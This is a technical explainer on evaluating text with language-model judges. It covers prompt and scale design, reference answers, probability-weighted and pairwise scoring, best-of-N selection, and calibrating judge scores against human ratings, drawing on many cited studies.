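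The labels matter even less. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* replaced the scores 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals and changed the order in which the rubric listed the levels. Across these versions, the rank correlation with human scores on 2,780 responses ranged from 0.564 to 0.596 for GPT-4o and from 0.480 to 0.524 for the small model Qwen3-8B. Correlations don't measure shifts in the average score, so a developer should still keep the labels fixed while comparing systems.

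### Described levels and scored examples

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's shortest prompt contained little beyond the task and the scale. The middle one added fuller instructions and three scored examples. The longest described every level of the scale and included scoring principles, more examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

For sentiment, the extra detail made almost no difference. For toxicity, the average error fell from 0.68 with the shortest prompt to 0.64 with the middle one and 0.50 with the longest. The size of the offset fell from 0.21 to 0.12, but most of that drop came from resolving the confusion over the −3 to 3 scale. Excluding that scale, the offsets were 0.14, 0.10 and 0.11, from the shortest prompt to the longest.

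That confusion can't explain the whole fall in individual errors. If the longest prompt had helped only on the scale from −3 to 3, the average error there would have had to drop to about 0.3, far below the average for any other scale. So the longest prompt probably brought the judges' ratings of individual sentences closer to people's, which should improve sensitivity as well as the average. It changed several things at once, so it's unclear whether the described levels, the examples or the request for reasoning caused the improvement.

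Detailed instructions seem to help most when a short prompt leaves the standard unclear. For example, "moderately toxic" needs explaining, whereas most people already agree on what a positive sentence is. Examples don't guarantee that a judge will learn the standard. GPT-5 still gave almost half of the best clock drawings less than the top score after seeing 30 scored ones.

Asking judges for reasoning has helped less consistently. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) tested judges on more than 70,000 items with human judgments and found that step-by-step prompts didn't reliably improve agreement with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models mark answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect. Reducing the amount of reasoning from medium to low didn't change how accurate or lenient the verdicts were.

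### A demand for harshness

Many developers respond to generous scores by telling the judge to be tough. Overton tried this in *LLM-as-a-Judge* with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The judge scored four models' output on a sentiment-labelling task, using nine criteria with five described levels each. The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, and the new one added three lines telling the judge to be extremely harsh but fair. The overall figures below are averages of the nine published criterion scores.

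| Model that wrote the text | Overall, original prompt | Overall, harsh prompt | Coherence, original prompt | Coherence, harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 4.53 | 4.39 | 4.89 | 4.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.52 | 4.34 | 4.84 | 4.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.55 | 4.30 | 4.86 | 3.63 |
| Phi-4 14B | 4.55 | 4.39 | 4.87 | 4.41 |

Overton concludes that telling the judge to be harsh made it draw sharper distinctions, because the scores differed significantly between the two prompts and spread over a wider range. But the significance tests show only that the scores changed, as anyone would expect from such an instruction, not that the judge got better at separating good text from bad.

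The gap between the best and worst model grew from 0.03 to 0.10 points under the harsh prompt, almost entirely because the judge scored its own model, GPT-OSS, more than a full point lower on coherence. On the other eight criteria together, the four models stayed within about 0.04 points of each other under both prompts. Relevance scores hardly moved, and every model averaged at least 4.99 on relevance under both prompts, so there was still an almost complete ceiling effect under the harsh one. GPT-OSS may write less coherent explanations, or the judge may have scored them too low because of the new wording. Overton had no human ratings that could show which explanation is right.

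In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's marking task, a longer, stricter prompt changed the kind of mistakes the judges made but hardly changed their accuracy. The judges saw a verified answer to each question along with the response. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of their mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, which included strict rules such as failing a whole response for one critical error.

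The average judge was right 96.5% of the time, or wrong about 35 times in 1,000. If that rate held for both prompts, wrong acceptances would have fallen from about 28 to 18, and wrong rejections would have risen from about 7 to 17. The offset would fall from 2.2 percentage points to nearly zero, but the total number of mistakes would stay the same. This helps anyone who needs the right pass rate, but it doesn't help much in finding the better system. The researchers took most of the "correct" verdicts from what at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on, which weakens the comparison.

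Strictness also depends more on the model than on the prompt's wording. With every prompt, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were accepting answers it should have rejected. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so this might partly reflect a preference for familiar work. Some judges already score student essays far lower than trained raters do, and asking them to be stricter would widen the gap.

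### Separate yes-or-no criteria

A developer can ask ten yes-or-no questions and count the yeses instead of asking for one score out of 10. Suppose system A meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time and system B 80% of the time, with each requirement met independently of the others. The counts average 9 and 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the standardised gap is 0.89 and 20 responses per system are enough to detect it. If the developer asked only whether a response meets all ten requirements, 35% of A's responses and 11% of B's would pass, and detecting that difference would take about 44 responses per system.

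This advantage shrinks if one overall impression influences all ten answers. When the answers correlate at 0.3, the standard deviation of the count almost doubles, and the developer needs 73 responses. Asking about each criterion in a separate request can reduce that influence, as it did for Sunkavalli's essay judges.

Separate requests don't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, though. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges on several criteria, compared judging all the criteria together with judging them one at a time. It measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, they scored 39.6 with the criteria together and 36.6 with them separate. Scores were lower with separate criteria in every language, by between 1.0 points in Yoruba and 4.9 in Urdu. Seeing all the criteria at once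 may help a judge match each fault to the right criterion, but the comparison doesn't establish why the scores differed.

The content of the criteria also matters. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied judges that look for errors in a text instead of scoring it, using 166 answers that AI systems had written from retrieved documents. Telling the judge the requirements each answer had to meet removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, the largest reduction of any change they tried. This didn't help the judge find more errors, but showing it the source documents did.

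A list of 25 general types of error was much less useful. On a test of instruction following, it increased the share of errors the judge found by 7.7 percentage points but raised the rate of false alarms by 19 points, so its main effect was to make the judge report more errors, whether or not they were real. Specific requirements appear to work better than a longer list of possible errors.

Any checklist also misses whatever its author left out, such as the creativity that teachers praised in the classroom activities.

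### Questions with one right answer

Judges often score generously when they see a response by itself, and Girrbach and colleagues suggest that this is because most responses look strong in isolation. A reference answer gives the judge something to compare the response with. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. Showing them the correct answer more than doubled the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, and the share of right answers that received a 4 or a 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%.

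This experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. The right answer that the judges scored was identical to the reference, so they only had to match the two texts. The rubric also changed from truthfulness to consistency with the reference. The scores for wrong answers, which fell from 2.32 to 1.60, are a fairer measure because those answers didn't match anything in the prompt. That drop accounts for 0.72 of the 1.71 points by which the gap between right and wrong answers grew.

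Other studies still find that a reference answer has a large effect. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages. Without a reference, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human annotators' judgments on a subset of the answers.

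In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two open Qwen models marked 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar cells. Neither could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without the answer key. With the key, the larger model rejected 16.6% of the correct answers and accepted 10.3% of the incorrect ones. Although its error rate was higher on correct answers, it marked 25.2% of all answers as correct when the true figure was 20.4%, because there were many more incorrect answers than correct ones.

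A reference can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a language-model judge marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers. It rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted and accepted 0.9% that they rejected, so its pass rate was almost 10 percentage points lower than theirs. It tended to fail answers that agreed with the official one but gave less detail. The trivia judges described earlier were too lenient, accepting many incomplete answers even though they saw the correct ones. The prompt should therefore specify how complete an answer has to be.

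Judges don't always follow the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong names or other entities, then had judges score answers that matched either the original or the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever answer matches the reference in the prompt. The scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the model had learned in training. In practice, the same conflict arises when the judge's knowledge is out of date. If a country has elected a new president since the model's training ended, the judge might fail the correct answer because it learned the previous president's name in training.

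### Tasks with many acceptable answers

A news article can have many good summaries, and a reference gives the judge only one of them. Kumar and colleagues measured how this affects a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when it checks sentences from news summaries for factual errors. Human annotators had found errors in about half of the sentences. In some conditions, the model also saw the original article, a correct summary written by a person, or both. The researchers repeated the test on short answers to questions with one right answer, using background information in place of the article.

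They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. As in the earlier pass-or-fail calculation, doubling the score and subtracting one gives the share of a true difference between two systems that would appear in the judge's verdicts, if its error rates are the same for both.

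| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy, summaries | How a 10-point difference would appear | Balanced accuracy, short answers | How a 10-point difference would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 1.3 points | 0.645 | 2.9 points |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 1.0 points | 0.919 | 8.4 points |
| Source only | 0.769 | 5.4 points | 0.852 | 7.0 points |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 2.4 points | 0.903 | 8.1 points |

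For summaries, the reference was useless by itself, and adding it to the article did harm. With both texts, the judge found 93% of the errors instead of 84%, but it also flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%. The judge became more severe and also worse at separating good sentences from bad ones. On an even mix of the two, a developer would need about three times as many sentences to detect a given difference between two systems.

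Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated any fact missing from the reference summary as unsupported, though a summary may correctly include a match date that the reference omits. The judge also seemed to rely on the reference when it had the article too, possibly because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article. The researchers didn't test that part of the explanation, and the result comes from one judge and one set of summaries. Two repeat runs of the conditions with a reference gave nearly the same figures.

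For short answers, the reference answer helped the judge more than the background information did. Some of that advantage again comes from matching text, since a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the background information (85.0%), and matching can't explain that so easily.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same contrast in tests of 14 decision models, which choose from a fixed set of verdicts without writing text. With a reference answer, 11 of the 14 got 90.3% to 93.4% of the verdicts right on JudgeBench, about as many as Claude Opus. On another benchmark, where many tasks had no single checkable answer, 11 of the 14 did worse with a reference than with a checklist. On that benchmark's tasks requiring precise instruction following, one small model was right 50% of the time with the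 checklist and 28% with the reference.

RevisEval, a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, adapts the reference to each response. A language model revises the response, and the judge uses the revision as the reference. This should stop the judge from penalizing a response merely for taking a different approach. The revision can't supply a fact that the revising model doesn't know, so it isn't a substitute for a verified answer or the original source.

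Legal cases fall somewhere in between, because a model solution shows which issues matter but another line of reasoning may be just as sound. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, gives its judges the model solution and also has them grade three control texts for each case: the model solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. The first control shows how high the judge's scores go. The second is competent legal writing that answers the wrong question, so a high score for it would mean the judge is rewarding style. If the model solution gets 90 out of 100 and the restatement gets 40, a score of 65 is halfway between them, even though it is about two-thirds of the full scale.

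## Can finer distinctions be had from probabilities or direct comparisons?

Both methods can separate responses that receive the same written score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, removes almost all ties and usually identifies the better response slightly more often than the written score does, but not every provider reveals those probabilities. Comparing two responses directly can help much more, though some judges often reverse their verdict when the order of the responses is swapped. A direct comparison also doesn't show whether either response is good enough.

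### The probability-weighted score

As the earlier example of three answers that all got a 4 showed, the probabilities behind equal written scores can differ. The weighted score uses those differences by multiplying each permitted number $k$ by its probability $p(k)$ and adding the results:

$$S = \sum_k k\,p(k)$$

Suppose a judge's probabilities for scores of 3, 4 and 5 are 30%, 60% and 10% for one answer, and 5%, 60% and 35% for another. The judge writes a 4 for both, but their probability-weighted scores are 3.8 and 4.3. Liu and colleagues introduced this scoring method in G-Eval, the 2023 study that found so many tied whole-number scores.

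The method works best when each permitted score is a single token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text. A model may write 3.8 as three tokens, and the probability of the first token, "3", is then a poor guide to the full score, as *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out. Developers who want 20 levels can use 20 letters instead of numbers.

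In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared weighted scores with most likely scores, using four judges and two sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. Weighted scores were more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test. On one of the sets, when GPT-4o's most likely scores tied, the better response had the higher weighted score 72% of the time. Lengthening the scale did not reduce ties, as GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of the pairs in that set with nine levels and 20% with 99.

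Asking the judge to reason before scoring reduced the benefit of weighting scores by their probabilities. After arguing for a 4, a judge assigns nearly all the probability to 4, so the weighted average barely differs from the single score. Llama 3.1 8B's weighted scores were right on 79.3% of pairs without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Newer judges that always reason before answering may have the same problem, but the study didn't include any.

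### Asking for a "yes" and reading activations

Girrbach and colleagues tested weighted scores and two other signals. One is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates this probability by dividing the total probability of the tokens that mean yes by the total probability of the tokens that mean yes or no. Keeping only the yes-or-no answer would discard most of the information about which response ranks higher.

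The other signal comes from a linear probe. The probe takes the judge's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, just before the judge writes a rating. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train these weights on pairs of better and worse responses.

The table shows how often each method picked the preferred response, averaged over ten sets of pairs. People chose the preferred response in some sets and GPT-4 did in others. The researchers broke ties between written scores at random.

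| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Girrbach and colleagues found that using probabilities brought gains of up to 5 percentage points. Weighting by probability helped Selene, Llama and Phi-4, but it made Qwen3 14B much worse. Prometheus didn't answer with only a number or a yes or no, as instructed, so its probabilities were useless. A developer should therefore try the method on pairs with known answers before relying on it.

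The probability of "yes" did worse than Selene's written scores and tended to lie close to 0 or 1. Values of 0.998 and 0.999 can still rank two responses correctly, but they match human ratings on a 1-to-5 scale poorly. Probes produced usable scores for the two judges whose weighted scores had failed, though their accuracy varied considerably between training runs. The probes' average correlation with individual ratings was about 0.46, compared with 0.59 for Phi-4's written scores.

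Weighting didn't improve the match with individual ratings either. For Selene, Llama and Phi-4, the average correlation was 0.59 to 0.64 with weighted scores and 0.59 to 0.63 with written ones. Finer scores help decide between two responses that would otherwise tie, but ties have little effect on a correlation over thousands of responses.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast in a test on computer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts by AI agents, one successful and one failed. It scored one pair 100 times. The written 1-to-5 scores tied 88 times and favored the successful attempt 12 times. Weighted scores never tied, but they favored the failed attempt 31 times. Breaking the written ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, compared with 69 for weighting and 77 for weighting over 20 levels.

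The gain was tiny for averages over many attempts. Kwok and colleagues measured the average score gap between successful and failed attempts, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. With 16 runs averaged, this ratio rose from 0.775 to 0.799 as they increased the number of score tokens from 1 to 20. A developer would need only about 6% fewer pairs to detect the same difference.

### When the probabilities are hidden

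Weighted scores and yes-probabilities need a provider that returns token probabilities. OpenAI doesn't return them for o3-mini, so *RubricRefine* (2026) reports weighted scoring only for three other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) assigns a probability of 0.00001 to any rating not among them. Probes need the model's activations, which usually means using a model with downloadable weights.

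A developer who can't see the probabilities can ask for the score several times, with some randomness in the output, and average the results, but this is only a partial substitute. With one run each, the 3.8 and 4.3 answers above would tie 41% of the time. With five runs each, they would still tie or come out in the wrong order about one time in seven. Five runs would also usually miss the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of a 5, since every run would probably give a 4.

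In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) averaged GPT-5's scores over five runs on 500 prompts, each with several responses. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Repeated runs can add information when the judge reasons before scoring, because its reasoning may cover different points each time. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, one weighted run was about as accurate as the average of 16 written scores. Averaging 16 weighted runs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

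### Comparing two responses directly

A judge that scores responses separately can easily give two good answers the same score. When it sees both, it only has to find a difference between them. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways. Its separate scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, tied on 59.8% of the pairs. When it compared the responses directly, it called only 3.9% of the pairs ties, although the prompt allowed that answer. On pairs where the separate scores tied but the dataset's reference scores did not, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time.

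But the order in which a judge sees two texts can also affect which one it chooses. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had five models compare student essays in both orders. GPT-4o changed 10.4% of its verdicts on one set of essays and 17.0% on another. Mistral 7B changed 42.8% and 51.4%. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of comparisons and, with a judge like Mistral 7B, brings back many ties.

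Order effects were also common in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, by Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026). Six open models compared pairs of German hospital discharge summaries, one written by a person and the other by a model. Depending on the judge, 17% to 34% of the verdicts flipped when the order of the summaries changed. Agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was only 0.20 to 0.50.

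One of the better judges, gpt-oss-120b, picked a different winner than the experts did in 41.7% of pairs. The experts favored the human-written summary in 84.6% of pairs and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge favored the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%, with no ties. Removing ties does not improve ratings when people consider the two texts equally good.

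Agreement was higher for absolute ratings, at 0.62 to 0.87, but this doesn't show that ratings are the more reliable format. Pakull and colleagues tested the two formats on different documents. For most of the ratings, the statistic also gave partial credit for near misses, which isn't possible with comparisons. Of gpt-oss-120b's absolute ratings, 57.2% differed from the experts'.

The judge's capability probably matters more than the format. On one of Wang and colleagues' test sets, GPT-4o's best result was 90.5% with direct comparisons and 88.0% with separate scores. Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.2% with direct comparisons and 79.3% with separate scores.

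Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more detailed, so no ranking fits all three verdicts. Separate scores avoid this because numbers always have an order.

### From comparisons to a scale

The Bradley–Terry model turns many comparisons into one number per response. It gives each response $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference:

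$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-(\theta_i - \theta_j)]}$$

If A beats B in 73% of comparisons, A's strength is about 1 higher. If B beats C equally often, the model puts A about 2 above C and predicts that A will win 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. When the verdicts form a circle, the fitted strengths are a compromise. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A once each, all three get the same strength.

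Because the model uses only differences in strength, adding 10 to every strength doesn't change its predictions. A pair of terrible responses can therefore have the same strengths as a pair of excellent ones. The size of a unit also depends on the judge. If a judge becomes more consistent, the better response wins more often and the gap in strength grows, even though the responses are the same.

Shibata and Miyamura used a related method, RankNet, which trains a small neural network to predict an essay's strength from a numerical representation of its text. It uses the same formula for the probability that one essay beats another. They compared a sample of 5,000 pairs of essays rather than every possible pair. They then rescaled the strengths so that the weakest essay got the lowest mark on the marking scale and the strongest got the highest.

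The table shows the average quadratically weighted kappa between the judge's scores and human marks. "By trait" means the judge scored several qualities separately and a formula combined the scores. ASAP contains school essays, and TOEFL11 contains essays by English learners.

| Judge | ASAP, direct score | ASAP, by trait | ASAP, comparisons | TOEFL11, direct score | TOEFL11, by trait | TOEFL11, comparisons |
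|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.635 | 0.170 | 0.373 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.426 | 0.485 | 0.630 | 0.122 | 0.533 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 | 0.238 | 0.532 | 0.645 |

Comparisons did best everywhere except with Mistral on TOEFL11, where the model reversed about half its verdicts when the order of the essays was swapped. The gains over direct scores are very large, but probably don't all come from better judgment of the essays. Kappa is lower when a judge is severe or uses a narrow range of scores, and stretching the strengths estimated from the comparisons over the full marking scale removes much of both effects. RankNet could also learn which features of a text tended to win, which the direct scores didn't use.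 It beat the Bradley–Terry model at every number of comparisons tested and did well even with 50 or 100.

Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that stretching the strengths across the full scale fails if the sample lacks very good or very bad essays. If the best essay in a class deserves 4 out of 6, it still gets a 6, even when the essays are ranked in the right order.

A few human-rated responses can fix this. Suppose people rate 30 responses spread across the range of strengths, and their ratings lie close to the line $3.3 + 0.8\theta$. A new response with a strength of 0.5 then gets an estimated rating of 3.7, and a cut-off of 3.5 corresponds to a strength of 0.25. The human ratings set both the level and the unit of the scale. The line needs checking near the top, because ratings stop at 5 but strengths can keep rising. The next section covers such corrections, which also work for ordinary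 scores.

A simpler version compares a new answer directly with the human-rated responses. If the new answer beats most of the responses rated 3 and loses to most of those rated 4, its score should probably be about 3.5.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often have a model answer the same prompt several times and use a judge to pick one answer. This is a demanding test, because the answers may be very similar and only their order matters. Landesberg measured how well judges do it with

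$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

where each quality is an average over prompts. A judge that always finds the best answer scores 100%, and one that picks at random scores 0%.

GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It chose the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

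The overall correlation looked better than GPT-5's choices because it also reflected differences between prompts. On some prompts all four responses were good, and on others all four were poor. GPT-5's scores often matched the reference scores on this, which raised the correlation but didn't help to choose among the four. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 of the numbers from 0 to 100, which makes ties more likely. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random choice among them has an expected quality of about 0.74.

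Including easy cases can hide a judge's difficulty in separating the harder ones. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though GPT-5 was no better at separating the original four. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because a formula that keeps scores in order also keeps tied scores tied.

Direct comparison had mixed results. On the 7,000 pairs, it raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of those pairs included an obviously unhelpful response. But when judges compared all six pairs among four responses, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring.

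Those two reversals come from only 100 and 40 prompts. With separate scores, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% in this small test and 21.0% in the main one, a much larger difference than the one between formats. A developer can't assume either format will do better without testing both on the kind of answers the judge will have to choose between.

Weighted scores seem more dependable for this task when the judge's probabilities are usable. Girrbach and colleagues had judges score answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, then compared the rankings with GPT-5-mini's. Weighting raised Llama 70B's rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48. It lowered Qwen3 14B's from 0.40 to −0.15, so the earlier warning about that judge applies here too.

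Kwok and colleagues combined the two approaches by showing the judge two attempts at once and calculating a weighted score for each. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% with a single attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 92.1%. Using this method to choose among the five raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, about 38% of the possible improvement. On a set of software repairs, with one attempt from each of three models, the corresponding figure was about 25%.

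They also found a way to avoid comparing every pair. The judge first compares 20 attempts in a ring, so that each one appears once in each position. It then compares every other attempt with the few that did best. With a top three, this takes at most 74 comparisons per task instead of 190. On one set of tasks, the judge chose a successful attempt 66.2% of the time with this method, compared with 67.4% when it compared every pair and 52.6% for a random choice.

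Even a perfect set of comparisons will rank one answer first when every answer is wrong. If a bad answer could do harm, the developer also needs an absolute check, such as a program that tests the chosen answer or a cut-off based on human ratings.

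## How can judge scores be calibrated against human ratings?

A developer can calibrate a judge model by having people rate a sample of the responses it has scored, then using the differences to correct its other scores. If the judge scores responses too high or too low by a consistent amount, a few dozen human ratings can remove most of that error, but calibration can't make the judge detect something it missed in a response.

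A calibrated judge can be accurate enough for one use and far too inaccurate for another. A teacher needs each essay's mark to be close to right, but a developer who wants a system's average score can tolerate large errors on single responses, as long as they cancel out and the reported margin of error is accurate.

### Correcting single scores

Suppose a judge's scores average 4.7 on a 1-to-5 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Human ratings of the same responses average 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.47. Three common corrections use a straight line to turn the judge's score $j$ into an estimate of the human rating:

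$$\hat h = \bar h + b\,(j - \bar j)$$

Here $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ are the human and judge averages in the calibration sample, and $b$ is the slope.

| Correction | Slope | A judge score of 4 becomes | A judge score of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | 1 | 3.40 | 4.40 |
| Linear equating | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 2.84 | 4.64 |
| Regression | 0.47 × 1.8 = 0.85 | 3.51 | 4.35 |

Mean-offset correction subtracts 0.6, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings, from every judge score. Textbook linear equating also stretches the scores to match the spread of the human ratings. Regression fits the line with the smallest total squared error. Its estimates stay closer to the average because some of the judge's high and low scores are noise.

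Equipercentile mapping converts a score at the 30th percentile of the judge's scores to the rating at the 30th percentile of the human ratings, and does the same at every other percentile. It doesn't assume that judge scores and human ratings are related by a straight line, so it can correct a judge that scores weak work too high and strong work too low. However, it needs enough human ratings at every level of the scale.

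Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Brazilian essays, scored out of 1,000. Sunkavalli calibrated each judge on some of the essays, tested it on 400 others, and repeated this 200 times. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Essays used for calibration | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
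| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the improvement that an offset gives. The difference between the offset and linear equating was too small to be sure of.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile mapping to overfitting, meaning that the mapping followed chance patterns in the calibration essays. A simpler reason may be that the mapping restores the full spread of the human scores, which produces larger errors than regression does. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them averaged about 0.52. With those figures, a regression line should leave an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or about 154 points. A line that restores the full human spread should leave 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or about 176 points.

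Sunkavalli found almost exactly these errors. So the method labelled linear equating probably behaved like regression, and equipercentile mapping probably did worse because it stretched noisy scores. If so, calibrating on more essays wouldn't improve equipercentile mapping much.

### Decisions at a pass mark

Correcting a judge's average score doesn't make its individual pass/fail decisions reliable. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and examined Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges. Before correction, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays, which had passing human scores, and wrongly passed another 1%. An offset estimated from 100 essays cut the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of the essays.

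Equipercentile mapping misclassified slightly more, 28%, but its errors were evenly split between wrong fails and wrong passes, so it would give the right overall pass rate. The offset would give one six percentage points too high. A school board that wants to know how many students passed might prefer equipercentile mapping, even though it is slightly less accurate for individual students.

Some of the misclassified essays may have had the wrong human score, since each had only one. But careful human raters can do much better than uncorrected judges. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli treated one trained rater's scores as correct and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. The other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the uncorrected judges wrongly failed a median of 66%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.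 People could mark the essays whose corrected scores fall near the pass mark.

### Predicting what a person would say

The straight-line corrections treat ratings as evenly spaced quantities. Ordinal regression instead estimates the probability that a person would give each rating. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a version called Bridge, which has three steps:

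1. Find the probability that the judge assigns to each score. If the judge reasons before scoring, run it many times and count the scores.
2. Summarize those probabilities as a single number, $z$, which is higher when the judge favors higher scores.
3. Use the human ratings to estimate how $z$ relates to the chance of each rating.

The basic model is

$$P(\text{human rating} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-(z/\beta - \alpha_k)]}$$

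where $\alpha_k$ is the human cut point for rating $k$, and $\beta$ adjusts for a judge whose scores are more or less spread out than people's. Suppose $z/\beta$ is 2 for some response, and the cut points for a 4 and a 5 are 1 and 2.5. The model gives a 38% chance that a person would rate the response 5, a 35% chance of a 4, and a 27% chance of something lower. That is more useful than a corrected score of 4.1 to someone deciding whether to check the response by hand.

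Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on five-level ratings and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They used 20 to 320 human labels. Bridge predicted human judgments more accurately than the judges' raw probabilities did, and its probabilities were closer to how often people gave each rating. Putting human-rated examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

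The model can also include features of the response, such as its length. All six judges scored long responses lower than people did, once the model accounted for the human ratings. This seems to contradict Katoch and colleagues, who found that judges on MT-Bench favored longer answers. Both findings can be true if people like long answers even more than judges do. In that case, removing a judge's preference for length would move its scores further from human scores.

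Bridge assumes that one number captures the judge's opinion and that the same adjustment applies to every response, apart from the effects of any features the developer adds. Its predictions can be wrong if either assumption is false.

### Estimating a system's average

For any set of responses, the average human rating equals the judge's average plus the average difference between the human and judge scores. A developer can get the judge's average cheaply from thousands of responses and estimate the difference from a small calibration sample:

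$$\hat\mu = \bar j_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i)$$

Here $\bar j_N$ is the judge's average on $N$ responses that only the judge scored, and the sum covers $n$ other responses that both people and the judge scored. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If both sets are random samples of the system's responses, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Its standard error is

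$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_j^2}{N} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and $s_d$ that of the differences.

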